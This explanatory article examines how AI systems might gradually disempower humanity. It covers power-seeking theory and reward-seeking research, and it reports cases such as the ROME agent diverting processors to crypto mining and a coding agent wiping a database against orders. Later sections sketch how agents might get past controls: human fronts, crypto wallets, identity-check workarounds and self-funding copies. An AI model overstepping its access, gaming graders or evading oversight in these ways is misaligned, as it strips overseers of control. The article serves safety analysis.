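# Human disempowerment through AI coordination and resource acquisition

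## What losing control of the future means

Human disempowerment occurs when humanity as a whole loses the ability to command resources and influence outcomes. It need not mean extinction, since people might go on living, and even live well, in a world whose direction they no longer set. Much of the research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) deals with a sudden version, in which a very capable system escapes its makers' control and overpowers them. A smaller literature deals with a slow version without conflict, in which AI systems do more of the work, hold more of the money and make more of the decisions until people can't change course even if they want to.

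Researchers describe two ways humans could lose control of the future. AI systems might seek power and gather it so gradually that nobody stops them. Or, even if no AI system seeks power, competition between companies and between states might shift work, money and decisions to AI systems because they do the job better or more cheaply.

### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal by itself. A chatbot asked how to cut a company's shipping bill writes advice, while an agent given the same job requests quotes, books the cheapest carrier and files a claim when a parcel goes missing. Giving the agent this job is delegation, whether or not a person reviews the result.

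Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or a social system such as a market or a state, does what people want. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, describes an AI system that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old place. Social systems can also be misaligned. A media market in which the most addictive programmes earn the most supplies what people watch, which may not be what they would choose on reflection.

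Power is anything, such as money, computing capacity, allies or legal authority, that helps an agent reach many different goals. Cloud-computing credit, for example, is useful both for designing drugs and for running scams. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power, either for its own sake or as an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps achieve another.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems that matter. The definition is limited to systems that matter because, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out, computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without the internet collapsing. Not every act of disobedience counts, either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss a coding system that wiped a company's production database after users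 had told it to change nothing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could cover that case, because its definition depends on whether people can "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 safety report's definition could not, because it requires "no clear path to regaining control", and regaining control of the coding system was simple.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. It is relative when people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. A pensioner might live well on dividends, for example, while her vote no longer affects what the government does. It is absolute when people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, worries that relative disempowerment could become absolute. He told the interviewer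 Robert Wiblin that the short run "probably looks really good for the average human", with cheaper goods and better services. After that, people would depend on a small rent from a machine economy they do not understand. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose the rent, but said they would be badly placed to defend it.

### Active and passive loss

In active loss of control, AI systems resist people by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss, people stop exercising control. The *International AI Safety Report* gives two ways this can happen. People may delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they may trust the systems so much that they no longer check them. For example, a bank's loan officers may be allowed to overrule its credit model but not have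 done so for years. The concern is based partly on research into automation bias, the habit of relying complacently on a machine's recommendations. Competition adds to the concern because a company or government that fears falling behind may delegate more than it would like.

The 2025 edition distinguishes active from passive loss of control but spends most of its chapter on active loss. It acknowledges that passive loss has received "particularly limited study". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition, which requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". A footnote limits the chapter to active loss, and a section on human autonomy partly covers over-reliance on AI.

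The 2026 edition also lists three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Passive loss can happen without the propensity, even with a perfectly obedient system. So tests showing that a model behaves well are evidence against active loss but provide little evidence about passive loss. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for loss of control scenarios, and argues that this is a reason to keep monitoring the components that could enable them as AI models become more autonomous.

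*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both "passively ceding control" and active subversion by AI systems as loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats human control as a matter of degree and points out that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, automated feeds that distort what people know about the world weaken their control over it.

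Passive loss may also be harder to undo than it looks. Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that extended use of AI systems wears down the skills that human overseers need. This position paper draws on research into automation and human-computer interaction to give reasons to expect the effect, but it does not measure its size.

### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues define loss of control differently. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Using that damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, they distinguish three degrees. "Deviation" causes less than about $1.4 billion in harm, a threshold they adapt from a United States government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great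 cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Their main argument is that society enters a state of vulnerability before any damage occurs. This happens when a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could get for itself, enough resources, access and permissions to cause loss of control once something sets it off. People can create this state by putting AI systems into high-stakes roles with wide permissions, because they misjudge the danger, accept it or feel they must keep up with rivals. AI systems can also create it, for instance by exploiting a security flaw to reach resources that nobody meant them to have.

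Loss of control is triggered by a malfunction, which may be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call "pure malfunction", an error with no wrong goal behind it. In their example, older GPT models could not handle a rare string of letters and, when users asked what it meant, explained the word "distribute" instead. Because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction during its service life, Stix and colleagues expect a state of vulnerability to end in loss of control unless safeguards keep that loss suspended indefinitely. A suspended loss might be hard to see, since a system could be accumulating resources before any harm occurs. For now, Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where AI systems run, which tools they can access and what they may do with those tools, though they expect economic pressure to erode such limits.

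This conclusion is partly true by definition, because a state of vulnerability is defined as one in which a malfunction is enough to cause loss of control. The definition doesn't show that everyday malfunctions would be enough in any real deployment, and confusing two words is a much less serious failure than becoming impossible to switch off. The more useful part of the argument is that dangerous access can build up while everything still works, and that people may grant it willingly.

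The route in which people create the vulnerability resembles passive loss, except that in passive loss every system may work as intended. For Stix and colleagues, delegation only creates the vulnerability, and something must still go wrong with a system. They place human disempowerment outside the scope of their paper because of its uncertain nature. Their measure, economic damage, would be poorly suited to it anyway, because an economy can grow quickly while people lose their say in it.

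### Five steps, two versions

The idea that humanity could lose control of its future slowly and peacefully is a chain of claims:

1. Control slips. People no longer can, or no longer do, correct and stop AI systems in roles that matter.
2. AI systems gain resources, such as money, computing capacity and legal authority.
3. The systems coordinate: they adjust their actions to one another in order to reach a result together. Where this works against the people they are supposed to serve, it is collusion.
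4. Human influence falls. Work, votes, purchases and protests change outcomes less than they used to.
5. The loss becomes permanent. People may notice and object, but they lack the means to reverse it.

These steps need not happen in the numbered order. An AI agent may acquire resources before humans lose control of it, since an agent with a budget and a legal position is harder to rein in than one without.

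The two versions also depend on different steps. If AI systems seek power, they have to pool their efforts at some point, unless a single system is strong enough alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a path "without any coordinated power-seeking", on which the third step can be unnecessary because competition already pushes everyone in the same direction.

| | Driven by AI systems that seek power | Driven by competition |
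|---|---|---|
| Control slips | Systems conceal their conduct or resist correction | People delegate more and check less |
| Resources | Systems gather them for goals of their own | Firms and states hand them over because it pays |
| Coordination | Necessary, unless one system is strong enough alone | Unnecessary |
| Human influence | Systems use their position against human wishes | Institutions need people less and heed them less |
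| Permanence | Systems block attempts to take power back | Whoever steps back loses to those who do not |
| Where it could break | Developers align the systems, or monitors catch them | People remain necessary, or rivals agree on limits |

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains that the competitive version could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming or seeking power. Preventing those behaviors would still help, because the versions can combine. A company that has stopped checking its agents, for example, would have trouble noticing a misaligned one.

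### What "gradual" and "non-violent" rule out

"Gradual" means that the change comes in small steps, many of which look reasonable when people take them. The term sets no minimum number of years, but it excludes a single decisive seizure, such as one system becoming vastly more capable within days and taking over, or AI systems everywhere turning on their users one morning.

"Non-violent" excludes war, armed coups, engineered pandemics and killing as ways of gaining control. That rules out much of what researchers usually describe. Of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found, four end in extinction, two in engineered pandemics and one in large-scale war. The term still allows lies, bribery, fraud, hacking and the ordinary force of law. An eviction order won by an AI-run landlord is non-violent in this sense, even though police can enforce it.

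Humanity could lose control of the future peacefully and still fare badly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that irreversible loss of control could mean humanity's complete and permanent marginalisation, not only its extinction.

### A short history

The fear that machines will displace people predates the computer, and Samuel Butler wrote about it in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, believed by 1998 that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over" (New Statesman, 2023). In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed that argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which focuses mainly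 on a sudden takeover by one system. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a slower failure in 2019, and in 2021 fellow researcher Andrew Critch described one that emerges from many interacting systems and companies. Kulveit and colleagues named the competitive form of this failure "gradual disempowerment" in January 2025, and in July they published a peer-reviewed version of their paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Between those dates, Duvenaud (2025) made the case in the Guardian Weekly in *Will AI make us obsolete?*, writing that losing control this way "wouldn't require any plots". Wider news coverage came on 19 October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026) followed a day later on the technology site Futurism.

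## Why AI systems would seek resources

Some researchers expect AI agents to gather resources even though nobody builds them for that purpose. They see this as a by-product of ordinary work, because money and computing capacity help with almost any job.

### The instrumental argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An AI agent has a goal and picks the actions that it predicts will best achieve that goal.
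2. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, more computing capacity and less risk of interruption.
3. A capable planner will work this out, even if nobody mentions it.
4. Agents with very different goals will therefore tend to pursue the same few means.

An agent looking for a better battery material can test twice as many candidates with twice the computing power, and none after someone switches it off. The same goes for an agent running an advertising campaign. Both therefore have a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, even without greed or a survival instinct. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an extreme case in which an agent assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole planet, including its people, into computers.

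Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the "instrumental convergence" thesis, in 2012. He argued that because certain means are useful for many goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad would find extra money useful for many purposes, for example, but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. A forecast of catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

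A gradual loss of control wouldn't require any single agent to seek that much. If a million agents each kept slightly more budget and access than their tasks required, people could lose a good deal of control without any agent aiming at it. But agents that seek so little extra might give it back when asked, and the loss would then be easy to reverse.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a mathematical form. It describes an environment as a set of states and actions that lead from one to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a plan that collects the most reward over time. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. At 0 the agent cares only about the next step, and near 1 it cares about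 the distant future almost as much as the present.

Suppose a household robot can switch itself off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it passes through a corridor and settles in the kitchen or the garden.

```
start ── switch off ──> OFF
  └───── stay on ─────> corridor ──> KITCHEN
                            └──────> GARDEN
```

Suppose also that the robot cares only about where it ends up, and that the three end states are worth 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. There are six possible orders:

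| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Four of the six favour staying on, although none of them rewards survival itself. With ten rooms instead of two, ten in eleven would favour staying on.

The proof takes any reward function that makes switching off the best choice and swaps the rewards for "off" and "kitchen". The kitchen is now the best place to be, so the robot should stay on. Every goal that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours staying on. The garden adds goals that favour staying on and have no such partner, so more goals favour staying on than switching off. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function. They prove that the branch with more options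 gets at least as many votes as the other, provided that it contains a copy of everything the other branch offers and that the environment meets some further conditions.

They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many possible goals:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the value of the best plan starting from *s*, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

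The conditions are hard to satisfy exactly in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues prove a related result that covers many more of these environments, including Pac-Man, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops on one final screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of situations. Most possible reward functions for the game therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble its real scoring.

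These results apply to optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Later theorems relax the optimality requirement, but the original ones also do not show that agents would accumulate resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would do so "to the detriment of any other agents". They add that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking, as they define it, disempowers others.

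### What the theorems leave out

Critics object most strongly to the conjecture. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a leaning towards keeping options open but denies that this amounts to a motive for disempowering people. Disempowering them might reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to deal with. Predicting a troubling kind of power-seeking requires a more specific assumption about what AI systems want.

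*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the idea that agents tend to preserve their goals, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require them to. This matters for human control of AI because an agent that does not protect its goals has less reason to stop people from changing them.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raised five challenges to the leading theorems, and the 2026 paper develops three against Turner and colleagues. One is that resisting shutdown doesn't imply wanting to disempower humanity. An agent with that aim would have reason to resist shutdown, but so would an agent that wanted to stay on to save the whales.

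Another challenge is a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. Agents might do so, which would give developers an easy way to retire them. Or a sophisticated agent might see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and treat the whole network as one way of being switched off. The number of states would then no longer predict what the agent does, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

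Thorstad also argues that counting possible goals does not show how likely each one is. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have had the opposite values and preferred to rob her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Neither fact makes the helper likely to rob her, because people acquire values through upbringing and moral learning, not at random. An AI system's goals likewise come from its training.

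These objections are strong against the theorems as forecasts, but weaker against the four-step argument, which doesn't depend on how common different goals are. An agent that wants to finish a long project has a reason to avoid interruption, whatever goals it might have had instead. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may not predict much.

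### Short-term and limited goals

Many tasks people give to agents have an end. Once an agent has booked the cheapest carrier for Friday's shipment, more money doesn't help it achieve that goal. Short horizons also weaken the argument. With γ at 0, the household robot compares only "off" with the corridor and ignores the two rooms beyond it, so a random goal is as likely to favour "off" as the corridor.

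Developers could try to build agents with short, modest goals, but customers will pay for agents that can run a project for months. An agent may also learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, like the system that ignored the coin and went to where the coin used to be. Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A key, much like money, is useful only as a means, but the agent had learned to treat it as an end. Another agent had learned to harvest trees as fast as possible in places with many trees. When researchers moved it somewhere new, it destroyed the forest there.

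Thorstad answers that such agents are very simple. A language model, by contrast, has learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and no known case of a goal going astray comes close to the scale that a catastrophe would require. But researchers still predict agents' behavior poorly. They lack a principled account of how agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, will behave in new settings. This gap led Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, to study more than 100 sequences of training tasks and test the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

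### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an open-source coding agent called ROME, reports that the agent took computing capacity that nobody had offered it. The report comes from ROME's developers, a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal network resources, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by performing long calculations. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code. The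 team found in the logs that ROME itself had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had diverted some of the team's graphics processors from training to mining.

No prompt had asked for this behaviour, and the tasks did not require it. The team calls it an "instrumental side effect" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning.

"Side effect" fits the evidence better than "instrumental". The team quotes none of ROME's reasoning from these episodes and doesn't report that ROME spent any coins or tried to. Coins would not have helped it repair software, and mining used up processors meant for its training. For the motive to be instrumental, ROME would have needed some further use for the money, such as paying for its own servers. ROME may have reproduced a familiar series of commands, since its training material drew on more than 20,000 code repositories and on terminal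 sessions from developer forums. It may also have stumbled on mining while trying out actions, as agents do in reinforcement learning.

Whatever the motive, the processors were doing work that nobody had approved, and the team learned of this from a firewall before seeing any sign of it in the training data. The team responded by building training tasks with hidden security traps and examples of an agent completing such tasks safely.

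### What training favours

If goals come from training, it matters which goals training produces. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about language models because they understand human morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model whose only goal was to give answers that earn approval would also have refused.

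*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish these possibilities. It studies reward-seeking, in which a model forms a view of what its grader (whatever scores its output) rewards and acts on that view. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that the grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

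Their method is to change what a model believes about its grader. They write synthetic news articles, academic papers and textbooks and train two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a compact way of writing loops in computer code, while the developer prefers the longer way. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare how often each uses the compact style:

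Grader gap = (compact style when the grader prefers it) − (compact style when the developer prefers it)

If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed its developer's preference instead would have a negative gap. The grader's and developer's preferences must conflict, because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

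Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the corresponding gap stayed small. The pattern extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than the early version's did.

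To check the measure, the researchers tried it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so the measure does seem to detect the trait, at least when it is exaggerated. However, the o3 results come from a run without safety training and may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

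Researchers are also trying to measure what makes a trait like this spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. With such measurements, researchers could test explanations that they now mostly argue about in words. One such explanation, proposed in *Physics of RL*, is that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

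Varied training can favor reward-seeking reasoning, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a company runs 10,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick can earn reward only ten times, while reward-seeking reasoning can still earn it 10,000 times. In the toy mathematical model behind this hypothesis, reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end, if the training is varied enough.

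The same reasoning could apply to resources. Extra computing time and wider access help with many kinds of task, so training on varied tasks might strengthen a habit of acquiring them if graders do not penalise it. This would support the instrumental argument better than counting possible goals does, because it concerns what training strengthens. It is still an extrapolation, since Højmark and colleagues measured a tendency to please graders, not a tendency to collect money or processors. Their definition also leaves open whether a model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, such as gaining influence later.

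A habit can spread even if no grader is looking for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

The left side of the equation is the change in the average level of a trait, *z*. On the right, *w* is reproductive success, *w̄* is its average, and the covariance measures how closely the trait and reproductive success vary together. In training, reproductive success corresponds to how strongly an update favours a given answer, which depends on the answer's reward. If attempts that reserve extra memory tend to pass more tests, training will make reserving memory more common, even though the reward depends only on the tests. Traits associated with failure become rarer. Soubki and colleagues tested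 their version of the equation on language models during training, and its estimates closely tracked the changes they observed.

The ROME team could have used its logs to compare the rewards from episodes with and without mining. Higher rewards for the mining episodes would suggest that training was strengthening the behavior. The team's account of the incident doesn't report such a comparison.

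## How AI systems can earn, hold and spend resources

An AI agent's habit of gathering resources matters little if the agent can't get or keep them. ROME took processors from its own developers, but an agent that kept to lawful means would have to earn money, hold it, buy computing capacity, hire people for jobs it can't do, and act through a company or a person willing to represent it. Agents have become much better at earning money in the past year. The other steps depend less on an agent's ability than on who will open an account for it, sign a contract or rent out a server.

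### Earning

The most direct measure of AI agents' earning power is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with Scale Labs. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. They include floor plans, jewellery design, animation, data analysis and web apps. A paid professional completed each project, and human evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

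In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model's successor.

Such an agent could support itself only if its earnings covered its costs. For the Fable 5 test, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $150 per project. Suppose a client pays $600 for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, and every attempt uses the full $150. The agent then breaks even if it succeeds a quarter of the time. At a success rate of 15.8%, it loses about $55 per project, and at 41.3% it makes about $98. Freelance work may therefore have begun to cover agents' computing costs in 2026. This rough estimate assumes that the newer model costs no more to run, that it does as well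 on expensive projects as on cheap ones, and that clients would pay an AI agent what they paid a person.

AI agents' work is still unreliable. When asked for a floor plan and a picture of a redesigned bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had faked with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Agents also have trouble judging their own output. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. Newer models are still unreliable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

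The index also leaves out the search for customers, since its agents are given a brief. Agents on iLands, which calls itself a "user-generated agent network", have had to find their own customers. Futurism's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that these agents sent the site in six weeks, most asking for paid work. One agent, Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a child, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. Its service listing had attracted no orders in 26 days, one outlet had bounced its email, and another had a policy against AI-written submissions. Yun explained that every action drained its token budget, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me".

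These are anecdotes from one platform, and the draining budget looks like a design choice by iLands, not evidence that Yun had developed a survival instinct. They do show that an agent can be able to do a job without being able to sell it. Tangermann notes that Futurism could generate such articles for free with ChatGPT, so the agents were offering something their customers already had.

### Holding money

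Banks open accounts for people and registered organisations. Cryptocurrency doesn't require users to be either, because whoever holds the secret key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for AI agents. The survey, first released in June 2026, comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic consortium.

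Giving an agent a cryptocurrency wallet takes little technical skill. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes AgentKit, a toolkit from the exchange Coinbase that lets agents manage wallets and publish smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can move money automatically. Another framework, ElizaOS, offers an agent that issues joke currencies and runs campaigns to promote them.

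Agents may also be better suited than people to very small payments. For decades, schemes to charge web users a few cents per page failed because deciding whether to pay took more effort than the amount justified. An agent can decide instantly under a policy its user has set. Allen and colleagues discuss x402, a protocol for such payments, and a Cloudflare service that lets website owners charge AI crawlers for access.

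Most of this money moves as stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the US dollar. The two biggest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask, so they could block an agent's stablecoin savings. The agent could instead hold bitcoin, which has no issuer, but the value of its savings would then rise and fall with bitcoin's price.

American rules mostly apply where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In 2013 the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, classed virtual currency exchanges and administrators, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters. An AI agent that earned and spent only cryptocurrency could avoid exchanges until it had to pay someone in dollars.

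Few agents seem to operate this way yet. Allen and colleagues conclude that AI and crypto are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration". IC3 research on more than 1,900 projects, reported in The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*, found that most AI-agent trading platforms offered no clear evidence that their agents traded autonomously. The platforms' tokens were still worth a total of more than $3 billion, so a high valuation is poor evidence that an AI system controls much money.

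### Buying computing capacity and hiring people

An agent with money can pay an AI company to run a model for it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $40 per million of output. On one coding test, the average task cost $6.72 at the "high" effort setting and $44.70 at maximum effort, which also scored worse than a cheaper setting. A self-funding agent would have to learn when thinking longer wastes money. It would also depend on the AI company, which could close its account.

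To be independent of the company, the agent would have to rent servers and run a copy of a model itself. That requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of open models, but the most capable models are closed, so an independent agent would have to steal their weights or use a weaker open model.

In tests that Allen and colleagues cite, models copied themselves elsewhere on the same machine, but copying onto outside servers was harder. Models could often launch a rented server or write a program that spreads itself, but they failed to complete the whole sequence and struggled particularly with identity checks. The tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the technical gaps have probably narrowed, but cloud companies can make identity checks stricter as agents improve.

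An AI agent could get past an identity check by paying a person to rent a server in their own name. Online freelancers already take written instructions from clients they never meet, so an agent with a wallet and a plausible email address might find someone willing. But if the client turned out to be a program with no identifiable owner, the worker would have nobody to sue for unpaid wages, and any police investigation of the server would lead to the worker.

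For physical jobs, an agent might eventually hire machines instead. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that pays a nearby robot for its time and energy. Before accepting, the robot's controller buys advice from another agent on whether the price is fair.

### Companies and human fronts

A company can hold a bank account, sign a lease and own other companies. An AI system can't found one in its own name because the law doesn't recognise it as a person, but someone could register a company and follow the system's instructions. The paperwork would look ordinary, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the owner was taking the system's advice or simply obeying it. An owner could also move gradually from one to the other. If she stops reading the contracts she signs, she gives the system much of the control it would have over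 an owner who simply obeyed it, even if it never deceives her.

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, might offer AI agents a way round company law. Their members vote through smart contracts on how to run a shared project and spend its funds. Allen and colleagues note that DAOs have run systems worth billions of dollars but suffer from low turnout and easily bought votes. Where votes come with tokens, an agent that bought enough of them could control a DAO's funds without being anyone's legal representative. It would still need a person or company to spend those funds on a warehouse or a power contract.

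### Sealed and open agent economies

So far these agents have been dealing with people and ordinary businesses, but they might also trade mainly with one another. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how such markets should connect to the human economy. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade, and they classify these economies by origin and by boundary. People may design a sandbox economy deliberately, or it may emerge by accident as they adopt agents. Its boundary with the human economy may be open, or sealed so that little passes between the two.

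Suppose two travellers' assistants want the same hotel room. One gives it up, and the other compensates it in a currency that only agents use. In a sealed market, where this credit can't be exchanged for dollars, the assistant can spend it on winning a later negotiation for its user, but can't use it to rent a server or pay a lawyer. An open market allows the exchange, so the assistant could do both. Sealing the market lets agents bargain without letting them use their winnings to gain power outside it.

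A market for AI agents can't be useful if it is completely sealed off from the human economy, because agents need to buy real goods and services, such as hotel rooms. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents a special currency, with humans overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. They see this mainly as protection against financial contagion. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another apparently drove share prices down faster than people could intervene, and a crash among AI agents could spread in the same way if the currencies could be exchanged freely. Overseeing the exchange could also help limit how much agents accumulate, since they would have to convert their currency to buy anything outside their own market.

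They instead expect a vast, unplanned agent economy with an open boundary to emerge by default. In the extreme case, AI agents would simply take part in the existing economy. No single company or government controls how open the boundary is. A firm that sealed off its own agents would lose business to rivals whose agents could pay suppliers directly, so sealing the market requires the rivals to agree.

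### An illustration: copies that pay for themselves

Suppose an independent agent could earn, save and rent servers without anyone stopping it. How fast would it spread? The following numbers are invented for illustration. A copy costs $3 an hour to run and earns $4, and it needs $720 in savings to start another copy. It saves $1 an hour, so it reaches $720 after 720 hours, or 30 days. Both copies then start saving, and the number doubles about every 30 days:

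Doubling time in hours = 720 / (hourly earnings − hourly cost)

| Hourly earnings | Saved per hour | Doubling time | Copies after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $1.00 | 30 days | 4,096 |
| $3.50 | $0.50 | 60 days | 64 |
| $3.10 | $0.10 | 300 days | 2 |
| $3.01 | $0.01 | About 8 years | 1 |

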